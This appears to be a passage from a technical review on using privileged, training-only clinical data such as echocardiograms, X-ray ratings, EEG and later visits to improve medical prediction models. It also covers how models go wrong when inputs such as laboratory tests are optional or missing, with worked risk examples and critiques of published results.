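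In *Echo2ECG*, Liman, Turgut and colleagues (2026) used echo images without the reports. An echocardiogram contains many short videos, each showing part of the heart from a different angle. They combined all the views from an examination into one set of features and trained a network to produce matching features from the ECG. The training data were 11,859 pairs from 6,836 patients, with each ECG recorded within seven days of its echo. The network started from an existing ECG model, so comparing the two measures the effect of this training. To test the features, they used the five most similar ECGs from a labelled set of about 300 to classify each new ECG as having a reduced, mildly reduced or normal ejection fraction.

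| Test data | AUROC before training with echo | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 0.688 | 0.785 |
| EchoNext (external) | 0.697 | 0.723 |
| UK Biobank (external) | 0.637 | 0.692 |

The gain was largest at the hospital that supplied the training pairs, so some of it may come from additional training on that hospital's ECGs. Reducing the echo content gives better evidence that it contributes to the gain. When Liman and colleagues trained with a single echo view instead of the full examination, the AUROC at that hospital was lower, at 0.747 compared with 0.785. The difference was smaller for detecting structural disease on EchoNext, where the AUROC was 0.743 with a single view and 0.757 with the full examination.

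Blood tests and vital signs can serve as training-only inputs, as an echo can. In *Transferring Clinical Knowledge into ECGs Representation*, Fernandes, Dutenhefner and colleagues (2025) used emergency department records to train an ECG network to match the features of a second network that reads the patient's clinical data. After fine-tuning, the ECG network had an average AUROC of 0.795 across many diagnoses, compared with 0.768 for a signal-only model and 0.826 for a model that also received the clinical data at test time. The training thus closed just under half of the gap between those two models. They report no spread for these scores, and the signal-only model had no comparable pretraining.

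Fernandes and colleagues also trained the ECG network to predict abnormal laboratory values, so that a doctor sees, for example, "high creatinine" next to a diagnosis. Its AUROC was 0.701, compared with 0.762 for a model that also received routine clinical data when making predictions. The ECG evidently contains some, but far from all, of the information in the blood tests. The researchers caution that a predicted abnormality does not establish the cause of the diagnosis.

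### Measurements between prediction and outcome

In these studies, x* describes roughly the same moment as x. Hospital records also contain later events, such as the visits between a first examination and an outcome four years later. Karlsson and colleagues use these visits to learn the course of the disease one step at a time. Their method has a guarantee, which can be explained with a two-step example.

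Suppose a memory clinic wants to predict, at a patient's first visit, the memory score two years later. Here x is the first score, x* is the score after one year and y is the score after two. Each is measured as a deviation from the average, in units that give x and x* a variance of 1. The true course is

x* = 0.5x + e₁ and y = 0.8x* + e₂,

where the noise terms e₁ and e₂ have variances of 0.75 and 0.36. A patient who starts one unit below average can expect to be 0.5 below after a year and 0.4 below after two. The number to learn is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

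The baseline regresses y on x and ignores the middle visit. With n patients, the variance of its estimate is about

(0.8² × 0.75 + 0.36)/n = 0.84/n.

The stepwise method regresses x* on x, then y on x*, and multiplies the two slopes. Its variance is about

(0.8² × 0.75 + 0.5² × 0.36)/n = 0.57/n.

With 100 patients, the stepwise estimate is as precise as the baseline would be with 147. Both methods have the same uncertainty about the first year, 0.48/n, so the gain comes entirely from the second. The baseline treats a patient whose memory suddenly collapses in the first year as noise, whereas the stepwise method uses that patient as a very informative example of how a low score after one year carries over to the next.

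The gain disappears if x determines x* exactly, because the middle visit then adds no variation to learn from, or if x* determines y exactly, because the second step then has no noise to reduce.

Karlsson and colleagues prove that the stepwise method is never worse on average than least squares, for any number of patients, measurements and steps. Their proof uses the Rao–Blackwell theorem. If an estimate still varies at random once a suitable summary of the data is fixed, averaging over that variation cannot increase its error. Here the summary is the fitted steps, and averaging the least-squares estimate over the remaining variation gives exactly the stepwise estimate. Their result assumes a Gaussian-linear system with noise that is equally large in every direction.

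The stepwise method's most doubtful assumption in medicine is that each state depends only on the one before it. If the first score also affects the final one directly, so that y = 0.8x* + 0.05x + e₂, the correct slope is 0.45, but the stepwise estimate converges to about 0.41. The stepwise method still has a lower expected error than the baseline with up to about 160 patients, because its smaller variance outweighs its bias. With more patients, the baseline is better. A noisy test can violate the assumption by itself, because the first score then adds information about the patient's true state that a single later score misses.

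Karlsson and colleagues tested the method on two diseases. For Alzheimer's disease, they used a research cohort of over 2,000 people and predicted the diagnosis and a cognitive score 48 months after the first visit, with the visits at 12, 24 and 36 months as x*. For multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, they used a registry of 1,143 patients and predicted early progression and the response to treatment. The stepwise method had a better average score and a smaller spread on all these tasks than a linear or logistic regression on the first visit. Doctors often judge myeloma progression by changes in laboratory values, so some of x* in the myeloma tasks is close to the definition of y.

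Assuming that every step follows the same rule improved the results further for Alzheimer's disease, but it removed the advantage over the baseline for myeloma, where treatment changes over time. For air pollution, the stepwise method improved 6-hour forecasts but was consistently worse than the baseline at 24 hours, probably because bias accumulated over the longer chain of steps. One remedy is to train a student model with the stepwise model as its teacher. In the linear case, the student is exactly a weighted average of the stepwise and baseline estimates, and developers can choose the weight on validation data.

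Bastian Jung and Fredrik Johansson extended the method to nonlinear models in *Efficient learning of nonlinear prediction models with time-series privileged information*. They assume that a hidden state changes linearly from one time step to the next and that the measurements are a nonlinear function of it. The guarantee still holds if the model's features match the hidden state up to a linear transformation. However, the method loses its advantage over fitting the outcome directly once the model has at least as many features as patients, because each step then normally fits the training data perfectly and chaining the steps gives the same predictions. Some popular flexible models, such as those with a Gaussian kernel, always have this problem. Jung and Johansson therefore use fewer random features than patients.

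In every experiment, the privileged models varied less from one training set to another than the ordinary ones, but they often had more bias. A network trained only to predict each next state did poorly because it could lose information that mattered for the outcome. Networks that also learned to predict the outcome from every visit did better than the ordinary network, but generalized distillation did not. On the Alzheimer's data, nonlinear models showed no general advantage over linear ones, so a hospital with a similar cohort could start with a linear model.

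The length of follow-up can be privileged information. If a patient leaves a five-year study after two years without having had the event, their outcome is unknown. *Enhancing SVM for survival data using local invariances and weighting* (Sanz, Reverter and Valim, 2020) describes an earlier proposal that gives SVM+ the follow-up time as x*, together with the fraction of the study that the patient completed. That fraction is 0.4 for anyone who leaves after two years, whatever the disease. Sanz and colleagues replace it with the estimated chance that a patient who has survived so far will survive a further period. If 90% of all patients survive two years and 45% survive five, a patient who leaves after two years has a 50% chance of reaching five. If 81% survive five years, the chance is 90%. They found that the most robust method they compared uses these chances without SVM+ and treats the patients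 who left as partly unlabelled cases.

### Chest X-rays for only some patients

Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a severe inflammation of the lungs in critically ill patients. Doctors need a chest X-ray to diagnose it but may not have one in the early hours. In *Learning Using Partially Available Privileged Information and Label Uncertainty*, Sabeti, Drews and colleagues trained classifiers on vital signs and blood tests from 485 patients. The privileged input, available for only some patients, was a rating from 1 to 8, averaged over several experts, of how strongly the X-ray suggested ARDS.

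SVM+ needs the privileged input x* for every training example. When only some examples have it, Vapnik suggested computing the slack from x* for those examples and using ordinary slack for the rest. Sabeti and colleagues also tested a version that, much like SVMΔ+, allows extra slack for patients with an X-ray but penalizes it. Separately, they gave each training example a weight between 0.4 and 1, according to the experts' confidence in the diagnosis. The test set had 162 patients with a record every two hours.

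| Classifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 76.6% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| X-ray ratings, Vapnik's version | 75.6% | 89.5% | 82.6% |
| X-ray ratings, extra slack allowed | 82.2% | 89.3% | 85.8% |
| Confidence weights only | 80.0% | 90.3% | 85.2% |
| X-ray ratings and confidence weights | 85.4% | 88.6% | 87.0% |

Sabeti and colleagues call the last column the AUC, but in every row it equals the average of sensitivity and specificity at a single alarm threshold, so it doesn't show whether a classifier ranks patients better. By these rates, about 720 of the 9,362 test records were positive. The last classifier found about 64 more of them than the ordinary SVM and raised about 147 more false alarms. Lowering the ordinary SVM's threshold might have produced a similar trade-off. The threshold matters here, since Sabeti and colleagues attribute the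 poor result of Vapnik's version to its estimate of the offset b, which sets the threshold.

The significance test covered only the positive records, so it ignored false alarms, and it treated records from the same patient as independent. The results for the confidence weights are more convincing because the weights raised sensitivity without reducing specificity and need no X-ray ratings. Such weights are plausible for ARDS because experts often disagree. *Leveraging Multi-Annotator Label Uncertainties as Privileged Information for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* cites a kappa below 0.27 for readings of these X-rays, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

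### Sleep and wearable sensors

Sleep laboratories divide the night into 30-second periods and assign each to a stage, such as deep or dreaming sleep. They rely mainly on the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. Watches use photoplethysmography (PPG), which tracks the pulse with an optical sensor on the skin. A model could therefore train on laboratory recordings with EEG as the privileged input x*, then run on PPG alone.

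How much an EEG teacher can help a PPG model depends on how much information about sleep stages the pulse contains. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking PPG-based Sleep Staging*, write that PPG models trail EEG models by a substantial margin, which they attribute largely to how the PPG models are trained. The pulse changes little within a stable stage, but heart rate patterns and pulse shape shift within seconds at transitions between stages, so they train their models to attend to these transitions. *How Far Can Wearable-Compatible Signals Go?* (2026) describes a more basic limit: heart and breathing signals reflect the after-effects of sleep on the body, whereas EEG records brain activity directly. An EEG teacher cannot close whatever part of the gap is due to this limit.

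Some sleep models compute a second input signal from the first. *On Improving PPG-Based Sleep Staging* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding derived signals, such as an artificial ECG generated from the PPG, substantially improved four-stage sleep scoring. The artificial ECG contains no information about the patient that the PPG lacks, but a network has to learn from real ECGs to generate it. The real ECGs therefore act as privileged information, much like the inputs that a model learns to predict in knowledge transfer.

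Nights recorded with both a wearable and full laboratory equipment are still scarce. The wearable tests in *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026) use three collections of such nights, from 100, 100 and 15 people wearing a headband or ear sensor. Even there, the sleep-stage labels come from the laboratory recording. The baseline has the same architecture as the pretrained model but starts from random weights, so the comparison measures the value of pretraining as a whole, as with the ECG and echo reports.

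Sleep recordings are easier to collect without expert scores. *Towards wearable-scale, transition-aware sleep staging for clinical populations* (2026) describes a case where only 25% of patients have expert scores, and a teacher model with 136.2 million parameters supplies soft labels for the rest. The student model has 30,421 parameters, few enough for a wearable device. On one very restless night, the student improved even though the teacher was right only 64% of the time, but the student's gains remain sensitive to the teacher's errors.

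Several other studies replace an inconvenient sensor in the same way. *RPM-Distill* (2026) uses radar to train a model that measures vital signs from video. *Uncertainty-Aware Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation with Prototype Learning for Multimodal Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jang, Shin and Lee, 2025) trains an EEG model to recognize emotions with the help of a model that receives visual data. *PULSE* (2025) reports that a student trained to match a teacher's features can collapse and produce nearly the same features for every input. Requiring the student's features to contain enough detail to reconstruct the signal prevented this.

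A weak teacher can also help here. In *Cross-Modal Representational Knowledge Distillation for Enhanced Spike-Informed LFP Modeling* (2025), the student receives field potentials, the summed electrical activity of the brain tissue around an electrode, and the teacher receives the firing of individual neurons. The student gained from the teacher even in sessions where the teacher or the neuron-firing signal did worse. The two signals may complement each other, or distillation may have helped regardless of what the neuron firing contained. A rerun with mismatched sessions could test the second explanation.

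### An electrocardiogram as a check on a pulse sensor

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of test on heart rhythm in *When Derived Measurements Mislead*. Their model judges whether the rhythm computed from a PPG signal can be trusted, rather than making a diagnosis. They used 50,000 four-minute recordings of PPG and ECG from 1,275 hospital patients and counted a PPG reading as reliable if the ECG gave the same rhythm, regular or irregular. The student receives only the PPG, but in training it also learns to match an ECG teacher's rhythm predictions for the whole recording and for each 30-second window.

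The teacher's AUROC for rhythm was 0.991. Guo and colleagues state that such figures qualify it as a reference but "do not demonstrate transfer". To test transfer, they measured the student's gain once, on 187 held-out patients. The student's AUROC was 0.025 higher than that of the same PPG network trained without a teacher (95% interval 0.012 to 0.027), and 0.0115 higher than that of a student whose teacher predictions came from randomly chosen recordings (interval 0.010 to 0.046).

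By subtraction, the student with shuffled predictions also beat the network without a teacher, by about 0.0135, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on having the right ECG. This split is uncertain, because the shuffled version was no better than the network without a teacher on the validation patients. In another validation test, Guo and colleagues shuffled the teacher's targets only among recordings with the same combination of PPG and ECG rhythms. The student's AUROC was 0.900, compared with 0.904 for correct pairs and 0.893 for no teacher. Most of that gain therefore came from information about the rhythm combination, which the label already largely supplies.

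The improved ranking also did not extend to the strictest alarm settings. A watch worn mostly by healthy people must produce very few false alarms, or most of its alarms will be wrong. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the student detected no more hidden irregular rhythms than the network without a teacher, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 18 points worse to 16 points better. A loss that emphasized these hard cases seemed to help at first, but Guo and colleagues dropped it because it did not reliably outperform a version trained with shuffled cases.

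Guo and colleagues then used the student to help a language model that received a heart rate and a rhythm computed from the PPG, but no ECG. They chose 300 recordings in which the PPG rhythm looked regular although the ECG showed that it was not. Without a reliability score, the language model accepted all 300 readings. Because the recordings were chosen to provoke this error, the rate doesn't measure how common it is in practice. The language model corrected 40.1% of its errors when given the reliability score from the network without a teacher, and 44.8% when given the score from the ECG-trained student (95% interval for the difference, 1.7 to 7.3 points).

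Scores from other patients also prompted some corrections, because any warning can make the language model more cautious. The right patient's score outperformed a wrong patient's by 21.7 points without the ECG teacher and by 26.2 points with it. With the teacher, the language model asked for unnecessary checks on 3.6% of the readings it had rightly accepted before, compared with 2.9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the provoked errors remained even with the better score.

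## What changes when a privileged input becomes optional

The students described so far run on x alone, even in a hospital that could supply x*. Developers who don't want to leave out a useful test may make it an optional input, which the deployed model accepts whenever a clinic has the result. The model's errors then start to depend on which patients get the test and why.

### Three promises about x*

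Developers can promise that a model never uses x*, that it always requires x*, or that it uses x* when present. A model that never uses x* computes f(x) for every patient. A model that always requires x* computes f(x, x*), so a doctor without x* gets no prediction. A model that uses x* when present computes f(x, x*) for patients who have x* and f(x) for the rest, so one product behaves as two predictors. With three optional inputs, it can behave as eight, one for each combination of available inputs.

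In practice, the number of combinations of missing inputs grows quickly. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (Weavil, Rigdon and Lotspeich, 2026) predicted hospital admission for 707 patients from ten measurements of long-term bodily stress, such as blood pressure and cholesterol. The records contained 16 combinations of missing measurements, with the most common occurring in 243 patients and the rarest in one.

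Each of these predictors has its own accuracy and calibration. If all are well calibrated, a doctor who acts on any risk above 10% can use that threshold for every patient. But developers often choose a threshold to reach a target on validation data, such as finding 90% of cases, and that threshold will usually differ between patients with and without the test. A single validation score combines both groups, so it changes with the share of patients who have the test, even if the model stays the same.

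Making an input optional also determines how to validate a model. In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) simulated 600 scenarios, combining different ways of filling gaps during development, validation and use. If the model allowed gaps in use, developers generally had to handle them the same way at all three stages. Otherwise the model performed worse than it could have, or its validation scores were misleading. QRISK, a British calculator of cardiovascular risk, is inconsistent in this way. Its developers used a method suited to complete inputs, but the deployed calculator fills gaps with average or most common values. Tsvetanova and colleagues say that each situation would ideally have its own model, but that this is uncommon in practice.

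### How an absent input causes errors

Most neural networks expect a fixed number of inputs, so when one is missing, software has to fill in a placeholder. If that placeholder never occurred in training, the network's response to it is arbitrary. Zero is a common choice and can be a very bad one. Suppose a model estimates fluid retention as today's weight minus last month's. If last month's weight is missing and the software enters zero, the model's estimate for an 80 kg patient is 80 kg of retained fluid. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) proves a general version of this for records that don't mark which values are missing. When the rate of missing values changes, the best linear model for the old data can do arbitrarily worse than predicting the average for everyone.

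A placeholder can also look like a real result. The stress index that Weavil and colleagues studied is usually calculated by counting unhealthy measurements, so a missing measurement is treated as healthy.

Relying on the stronger input also causes errors. Suppose x* measures the outcome exactly and x is a noisy version of it, with a correlation of 0.7. A regression on both inputs gives x* all the weight and x none. If x* is then missing and the software fills in the average of x*, every patient gets the same prediction, although a regression on x alone would have explained 49% of the variance. Neural networks rarely ignore the weaker input completely, but once the network can predict the labels from x*, further training does little to improve the part that processes x.

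The hardest problem is that the absence of an input can itself be informative. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 types of laboratory test in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For many common tests, the time at which a doctor requested the test predicted death within three years better than the result did, according to Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*. Doctors order tests when they are worried, often for reasons that are not in the record, such as how the patient looks.

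A missing input can also be a sign of a worse condition. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives the example of an emergency department asking whether a patient with a head injury takes blood thinners. Patients with a severe brain injury may be unable to answer, so a missing answer is evidence of a severe injury.

### A test for worried doctors

An invented example shows how large the errors can be. A model's only input is a test that detects 80% of ill patients and is negative in 90% of healthy ones. Developers train the model on 1,000 patients, 140 of them ill, who all had the test. The test is positive in 112 of the ill patients and 86 of the 860 healthy ones, so the model learns a risk of 112/198 ≈ 57% after a positive test and 28/802 ≈ 3.5% after a negative one. If the result is missing, the model can only average over the possible results, which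 gives 14%.

The hospital that uses the model has the same kind of patients, and 140 in 1,000 are again ill. But doctors there order the test for only 200 of the 1,000, and half of those 200 are ill. Of the 800 untested patients, 40 are ill.

| Patients in use | Number | Ill | Model's risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 90 | 80 | 57% | 89% |
| Negative test | 110 | 20 | 3.5% | 18% |
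| No test | 800 | 40 | 14% | 5% |

The model is wrong for all three groups, although the test works exactly as before. A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 0.8/0.1 = 8, which raises a 14% risk to 57%. The patients whom doctors chose to test start with a 50% risk, so a positive result raises theirs to 89%.

The model also ranks the groups in the wrong order. Patients with a negative test are more than three times as likely to be ill as untested patients, but the model assigns them a quarter of the risk it assigns untested patients. As a result, the AUROC falls from 0.85 in development to 0.73 in use, while the correct risks would give 0.83. Among tested patients it is still 0.85, so a validation study that dropped incomplete records would miss the problem. Comparing average risks would barely reveal it either, because the model's average prediction is 16.7%, close to the true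 14%.

The decision threshold fails for a related reason. The development data produce only two predictions, 3.5% and 57%, so every threshold between them gives the same decisions, and tuning cannot distinguish 10% from 30%. In use, a 10% threshold raises an alarm for all 800 untested patients, while a 30% threshold raises none for them. Both miss the 110 patients with a negative test, whose true risk is 18%.

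### Why hiding the test at random does not help

Modality dropout randomly hides whole inputs during training, as the Knockout method does with x*. This solves two of the problems above, because the network trains on examples containing the placeholder and has to learn from x as well.

In the example, however, hiding the test result at random changes nothing. If the developers hide it for 500 of their 1,000 patients, about 70 of the 500 are ill. The network learns that a missing test means a risk of 14%, and more training data only reinforce this estimate. Random hiding removes any link between a patient's health and a missing test, but at the hospital that link is strong. The predictions for tested patients also stay at 57% and 3.5%.

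Catoire and colleagues explain the difference using two probabilities that a model could aim for. One is the probability of the outcome given the values that are present. The other also takes into account which values are present. In the example, 14% is the right risk for a patient who missed the test because the machine was broken, and 5% is the right risk for a patient whose doctor saw no need for it. A model trained with random hiding cannot distinguish these patients. Learning the 5% requires records from a place where doctors choose whom to test.

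### Impute, flag or fit separate models

Statisticians who build clinical prediction models have three main ways of handling gaps.

Imputation fills each gap with a value predicted from the patient's other data. Regression imputation uses a single predicted value, while multiple imputation draws several plausible values and combines the results. Both need only one prediction model. They are suitable if untested patients resemble tested patients with the same recorded data, for example when a laboratory loses samples.

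*Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues, 2022) compared multiple imputation with regression imputation in 864 simulated settings. If the deployed model required every input, multiple imputation using the outcome was the best way to fill gaps in the training data. If the deployed model allowed gaps, it was better to omit the outcome, which is unknown for a new patient. Regression imputation did badly whenever it used the outcome, because this artificially strengthens the link between the inputs and the outcome. When it omitted the outcome, it did about as well as multiple imputation. It is also easier to run in a clinic, because multiple imputation for a new patient generally requires the original development data.

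Imputation fails when doctors choose whom to test for reasons that aren't in the record. Suppose the developers in the example had used the hospital's own records, fitted the model to the 200 tested patients and filled in the missing test results with values typical of those patients. The model would then predict a 50% risk for the untested patients, ten times the true figure.

A missingness indicator is an extra input that equals 1 if the test is missing and 0 otherwise. With the hospital's 1,000 records, a model with an indicator can learn all three correct risks. Sisk and colleagues found that indicators slightly improved predictions if the deployed model allowed missing inputs and absence depended on the missing value or the outcome. Indicators made predictions worse if the deployed model required every input and absence depended on the outcome. A flexible model may not need a separate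 indicator. Catoire and colleagues cite a proof that almost any fixed rule for filling gaps leads to the best possible predictions, given enough data, if the model trains on the filled-in values. This is probably because the model can learn to recognize a filled-in value and treat it as a sign that the test is missing.

The remaining approach is to fit a separate model, or pattern submodel, for each combination of available inputs. Mercaldo and Blume (2018), in *Missing data and prediction*, recommend fitting each one only to patients with that combination. If the developers instead fitted the model for untested patients to all 1,000 records and ignored the test results, it would predict 14% again. The overall expected loss is a weighted average of the losses in these groups, so minimizing each group's loss minimizes the overall loss. This argument needs no assumption about why values are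 missing, but it doesn't apply to AUROC, which compares patients across groups. In simulations and in data from 9,105 patients, pattern submodels generally outperformed the alternatives, including multiple imputation.

The weakness of pattern submodels is sample size. *Sharing pattern submodels for prediction with missing values* (2022) points out that each submodel learns from only some of the patients, which makes its estimates unstable, even though the best submodels may have much in common. Weavil and colleagues had about 120 admissions to divide among their 16 combinations. Their pattern submodels did better than the simpler methods when tested on the patients they were fitted to, but not in cross-validation. The researchers couldn't cross-validate the models that treated "missing" as its own category, because some categories were too rare. For example, only two patients lacked a body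 mass index.

### When test-ordering habits change

Predictions from indicators and pattern submodels depend on how doctors decided whom to test. In the example, both methods predict a risk of 89% after a positive test, 18% after a negative one and 5% without a test. If the hospital starts testing everyone, 198 of 1,000 patients test positive and 802 test negative, so the average predicted risk is 32%, although only 14% are ill. If the test becomes unavailable, everyone gets a predicted risk of 5%. In both situations, the model that was wrong before, which predicts 57% after a positive test, 3.5% after a negative one and 14% without a test, is now exactly right.

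Groenwold simulated such changes with 20,000 artificial patients, about 34% of whom had the outcome. In the development data, the predictor was missing for about half of the patients, and whether it was missing depended partly on an unrecorded risk factor. The table gives the average error in percentage points, which is positive if the model overestimated the risk.

| Testing when the model is in use | Indicator: AUROC | Indicator: average error | Multiple imputation: AUROC | Multiple imputation: average error |
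|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in development | 0.699 | −0.4 | 0.622 | −0.5 |
| Everyone tested | 0.663 | +10.4 | 0.663 | −4.2 |
| Random half tested | 0.541 | −2.4 | 0.663 | −4.3 |
| Nobody tested | 0.500 | −15.1 | Not possible | Not possible |

While testing habits stayed the same, the indicator model outperformed even a model with complete data, which had an AUROC of 0.663, because a missing result was informative about the unrecorded risk factor. When testing became random, the indicator model's AUROC fell almost to chance. Its average error in that row is small only because its overestimates for tested patients and underestimates for untested ones nearly cancel. The imputation model's AUROC of 0.663 in the same row is probably too optimistic, because it equals the score with complete data and Groenwold's imputation used the outcome, which a doctor making a prediction doesn't have.

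Doctors' habits in ordering tests differ between hospitals, change with guidelines and depend on money. *MultiModN* (Swamy, Satayeva and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that learns to associate a missing scan with mild disease because doctors order fewer scans for less ill patients. At a clinic that cannot afford a scanner, the network would classify severely ill patients as low-risk.

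The model can also change doctors' test-ordering habits. Groenwold argues that doctors who know that ordering a cholesterol test affects the predicted risk may order it for different reasons, so the presence of the test no longer means what it originally did. This is more likely with a printed score chart, which lists its inputs, than with software that runs unseen in the record system. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* adds that a model relying on test orders may only repeat a suspicion the doctor already had, and cites a model for the early detection of sepsis as an example.

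### What a training-only input avoids

A model that never takes x* as input needs no method for filling in missing values of x* and no second predictor to calibrate. Its output does not depend on whether a doctor ordered the test, and one validation study on x covers every patient. In the example, such a model has no inputs left and gives everyone a risk of 14%, which is the correct average whether the hospital tests everyone, nobody or only the patients who worry its doctors. However, a patient with a positive test also gets 14%, when the true risk is 89%, and the doctor has to take the result into account without the model's help. The same problems with missing inputs still arise if the ordinary input x includes blood tests that some patients lack.

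Using x* only in training does not remove the bias that comes from which patients had x* recorded. Patients with more data in their records tend to be sicker. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found that, among 10,000 patients who received anaesthetic care, those in class 4 of the standard scale of health before surgery had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as those in class 1, the healthiest. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* lists the same bias among its limitations, since doctors test more often as the disease gets worse.

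Suppose the developers in the example train a student only on the 200 patients who had the test. Half of them are ill, so the student predicts 50% for everyone, although the true rate is 14%. A baseline trained on the same 200 patients makes the same error, so comparing the two won't reveal it, and neither will evaluating the student only on patients who had the test.

The simplest solution is to keep the untested patients in the training set with their ordinary labels, much as Sabeti and colleagues did with patients who had no X-ray rating. In the example, the tested patients' soft labels average 50% and the untested patients' labels average 5%, so the average over all patients is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%. This is impossible if the test also supplies the diagnosis, as an echocardiogram often does, because the untested patients then have no label. Developers can instead give more weight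 to tested patients who resemble the untested ones, but this only works if x contains the doctors' reasons for ordering the test. In the example x contains none of these reasons, so all the weights would be equal and the student would still predict 50%.

Selection can also offset the gain from unlabelled pairs of x and x*. A teacher trained on the 200 tested patients learns risks of 89% and 18%. If developers use it to label 1,000 people from a screening programme that tests everyone, its soft labels average 32% instead of 14%, and the student learns this overestimate even though it never receives a test result. An ECG model for smartwatches could inherit the same error from a teacher trained on patients whom doctors had sent for an echocardiogram. Developers can check for this error only if they have outcomes for a sample of people who had no medical reason for an echocardiogram.

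## Measured effects of absent inputs and ways to keep predictions reliable

Removing an input from a trained model usually makes its predictions worse, by an amount that depends on the model as much as on the input. Researchers usually measure this by removing the input at random or from every patient in the test set. The input's absence then carries no information about the patient, so the results leave out the errors that arise when doctors choose which patients to test.

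### Intensive care without notes or vital signs

*Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith, 2025) uses data from patients' first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether they will die in hospital. One network receives 17 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, for each hour. Another receives the clinical notes, and a logistic regression combines the two networks' risk estimates. If either kind of data is missing, the system uses only the other network's estimate, after recalibrating it to match the frequencies of death observed in validation data.

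The table gives results for 2,448 test stays, about 11% of which ended in death. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, so lower is better. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme.

| Inputs available | AUROC | AUPRC | Brier score | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and notes | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.067 | 0.98 |
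| Vital signs only, not recalibrated | 0.855 | 0.485 | 0.075 | 0.87 |
| Vital signs only, recalibrated | 0.854 | 0.456 | 0.075 | 0.83 |
| Notes only, not recalibrated | 0.876 | 0.526 | 0.105 | 0.92 |
| Notes only, recalibrated | 0.873 | 0.473 | 0.072 | 1.00 |

The deployed system uses the recalibrated rows, so its AUPRC fell from 0.565 to 0.456 without notes and to 0.473 without vital signs. The missing input accounts for only part of these losses. Recalibration caused more than half of the loss without vital signs, since the notes network alone had an AUPRC of 0.526 before recalibration. Bakumenko and colleagues used isotonic regression, which maps the predicted risks onto a rising step function. All patients on one step get the same risk, so the model can no longer rank them against each other. A smooth curve would have kept the ranking and could still have corrected the notes network's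 raw risks, which were much too high.

The published calibration error rose only slightly, from 0.133 with both inputs to 0.144 without notes. This measure is the average gap between predicted and observed risk across 20 groups of patients, sorted by predicted risk. An average gap of 13 percentage points is hard to believe for a model with a nearly ideal slope and a population in which 11% die. The published error is also about twice the Brier score in every row. Averaging each patient's distance between predicted risk and outcome would be expected to give about that value, so the software may have computed that average instead. The calibration slopes are a better guide. Without notes, the slope is 0.83 (95% interval 0.70 to 0.96), which means the fallback's predicted risks are too extreme.

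The study also excluded stays that had no notes, so the test patients "without notes" all had notes that the researchers withheld. Patients whose notes are really missing may differ from them.

### Emergency records and a benchmark of nine data sets

Sampath, Pratheesh and colleagues (2025), in *The Multimodal Paradox*, measured how missing inputs affect accuracy and fairness in two collections of emergency department records. On the first, which includes chest X-rays, their model predicted whether the hospital would admit the patient, and on the second, whether the patient would need intensive care within 24 hours. They trained the models on all inputs and then hid each input at random with a fixed probability. Hiding 10% to 20% of the inputs noticeably lowered accuracy. Fairness, measured by comparing the share of patients flagged and the share of true cases found across race and sex, also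 got worse.

Those measures can mislead, because a model that flags everyone treats all groups alike. The model that received only the chest X-ray flagged nearly every patient regardless of race or sex, and its AUROC was 0.513. More worryingly, the model that received only vital signs found 69.4% of the white patients who needed intensive care but 56.5% of the non-white patients who did. If such a model takes over whenever other inputs are missing, this gap will appear most often in hospitals with incomplete records.

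*MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared six network designs on nine data sets, from sleep recordings to intensive-care records. Some runs hid 20% or 50% of the input channels, such as the leads of an ECG, and others cut out gaps that added up to the same share of every channel. With half of the channels hidden, the AUROC for sleep stages fell from 0.984 to 0.960 for one network, ShaSpec, and from 0.932 to 0.797 for another, FuseMoE. Networks with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each case through a few specialized sub-networks, lost the most in 16 of 18 comparisons with missing channels.

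A model that loses more accuracy when data are missing can still be the better choice. Averaged over all the data sets and types of missing data, ShaSpec's score fell by 0.012, from 0.799 to 0.787, while that of a network called Maestro fell by 0.031, from 0.856 to 0.825. Maestro was still more accurate with missing data than ShaSpec was with complete data.

In most of these runs, the training data had the same share of gaps as the test data, so the networks could adapt. In one check, Zheng and colleagues trained three networks on one ECG collection, fitted a new final layer to another, and hid half of the leads only at test time. The AUROC fell by 0.014 for the most robust network and by 0.070 for the least robust.

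They also tried filling in the missing signal with a generative model before classifying the ECG. This raised the AUROC by up to 0.038 when the leads had gaps, but lowered it by 0.006 to 0.028 when whole leads were missing. The generator worked on each lead separately, so it had no signal to use when a whole lead was missing. A generator that used the other leads might do better, although it would not give the classifier any new information about the patient.

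### Age and sex as optional fields

Removing simple clinical fields can reduce a model's performance more on external data than on internal data. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports the effect of removing the patient's age, sex or both from a model's inputs. On data from the same source as the training data, the median AUROC across diagnoses was 0.740, and no removal changed it by more than 0.004. On MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records from Boston, the full model had a median AUROC of 0.642, and the removals lowered it by 0.013 to 0.023.

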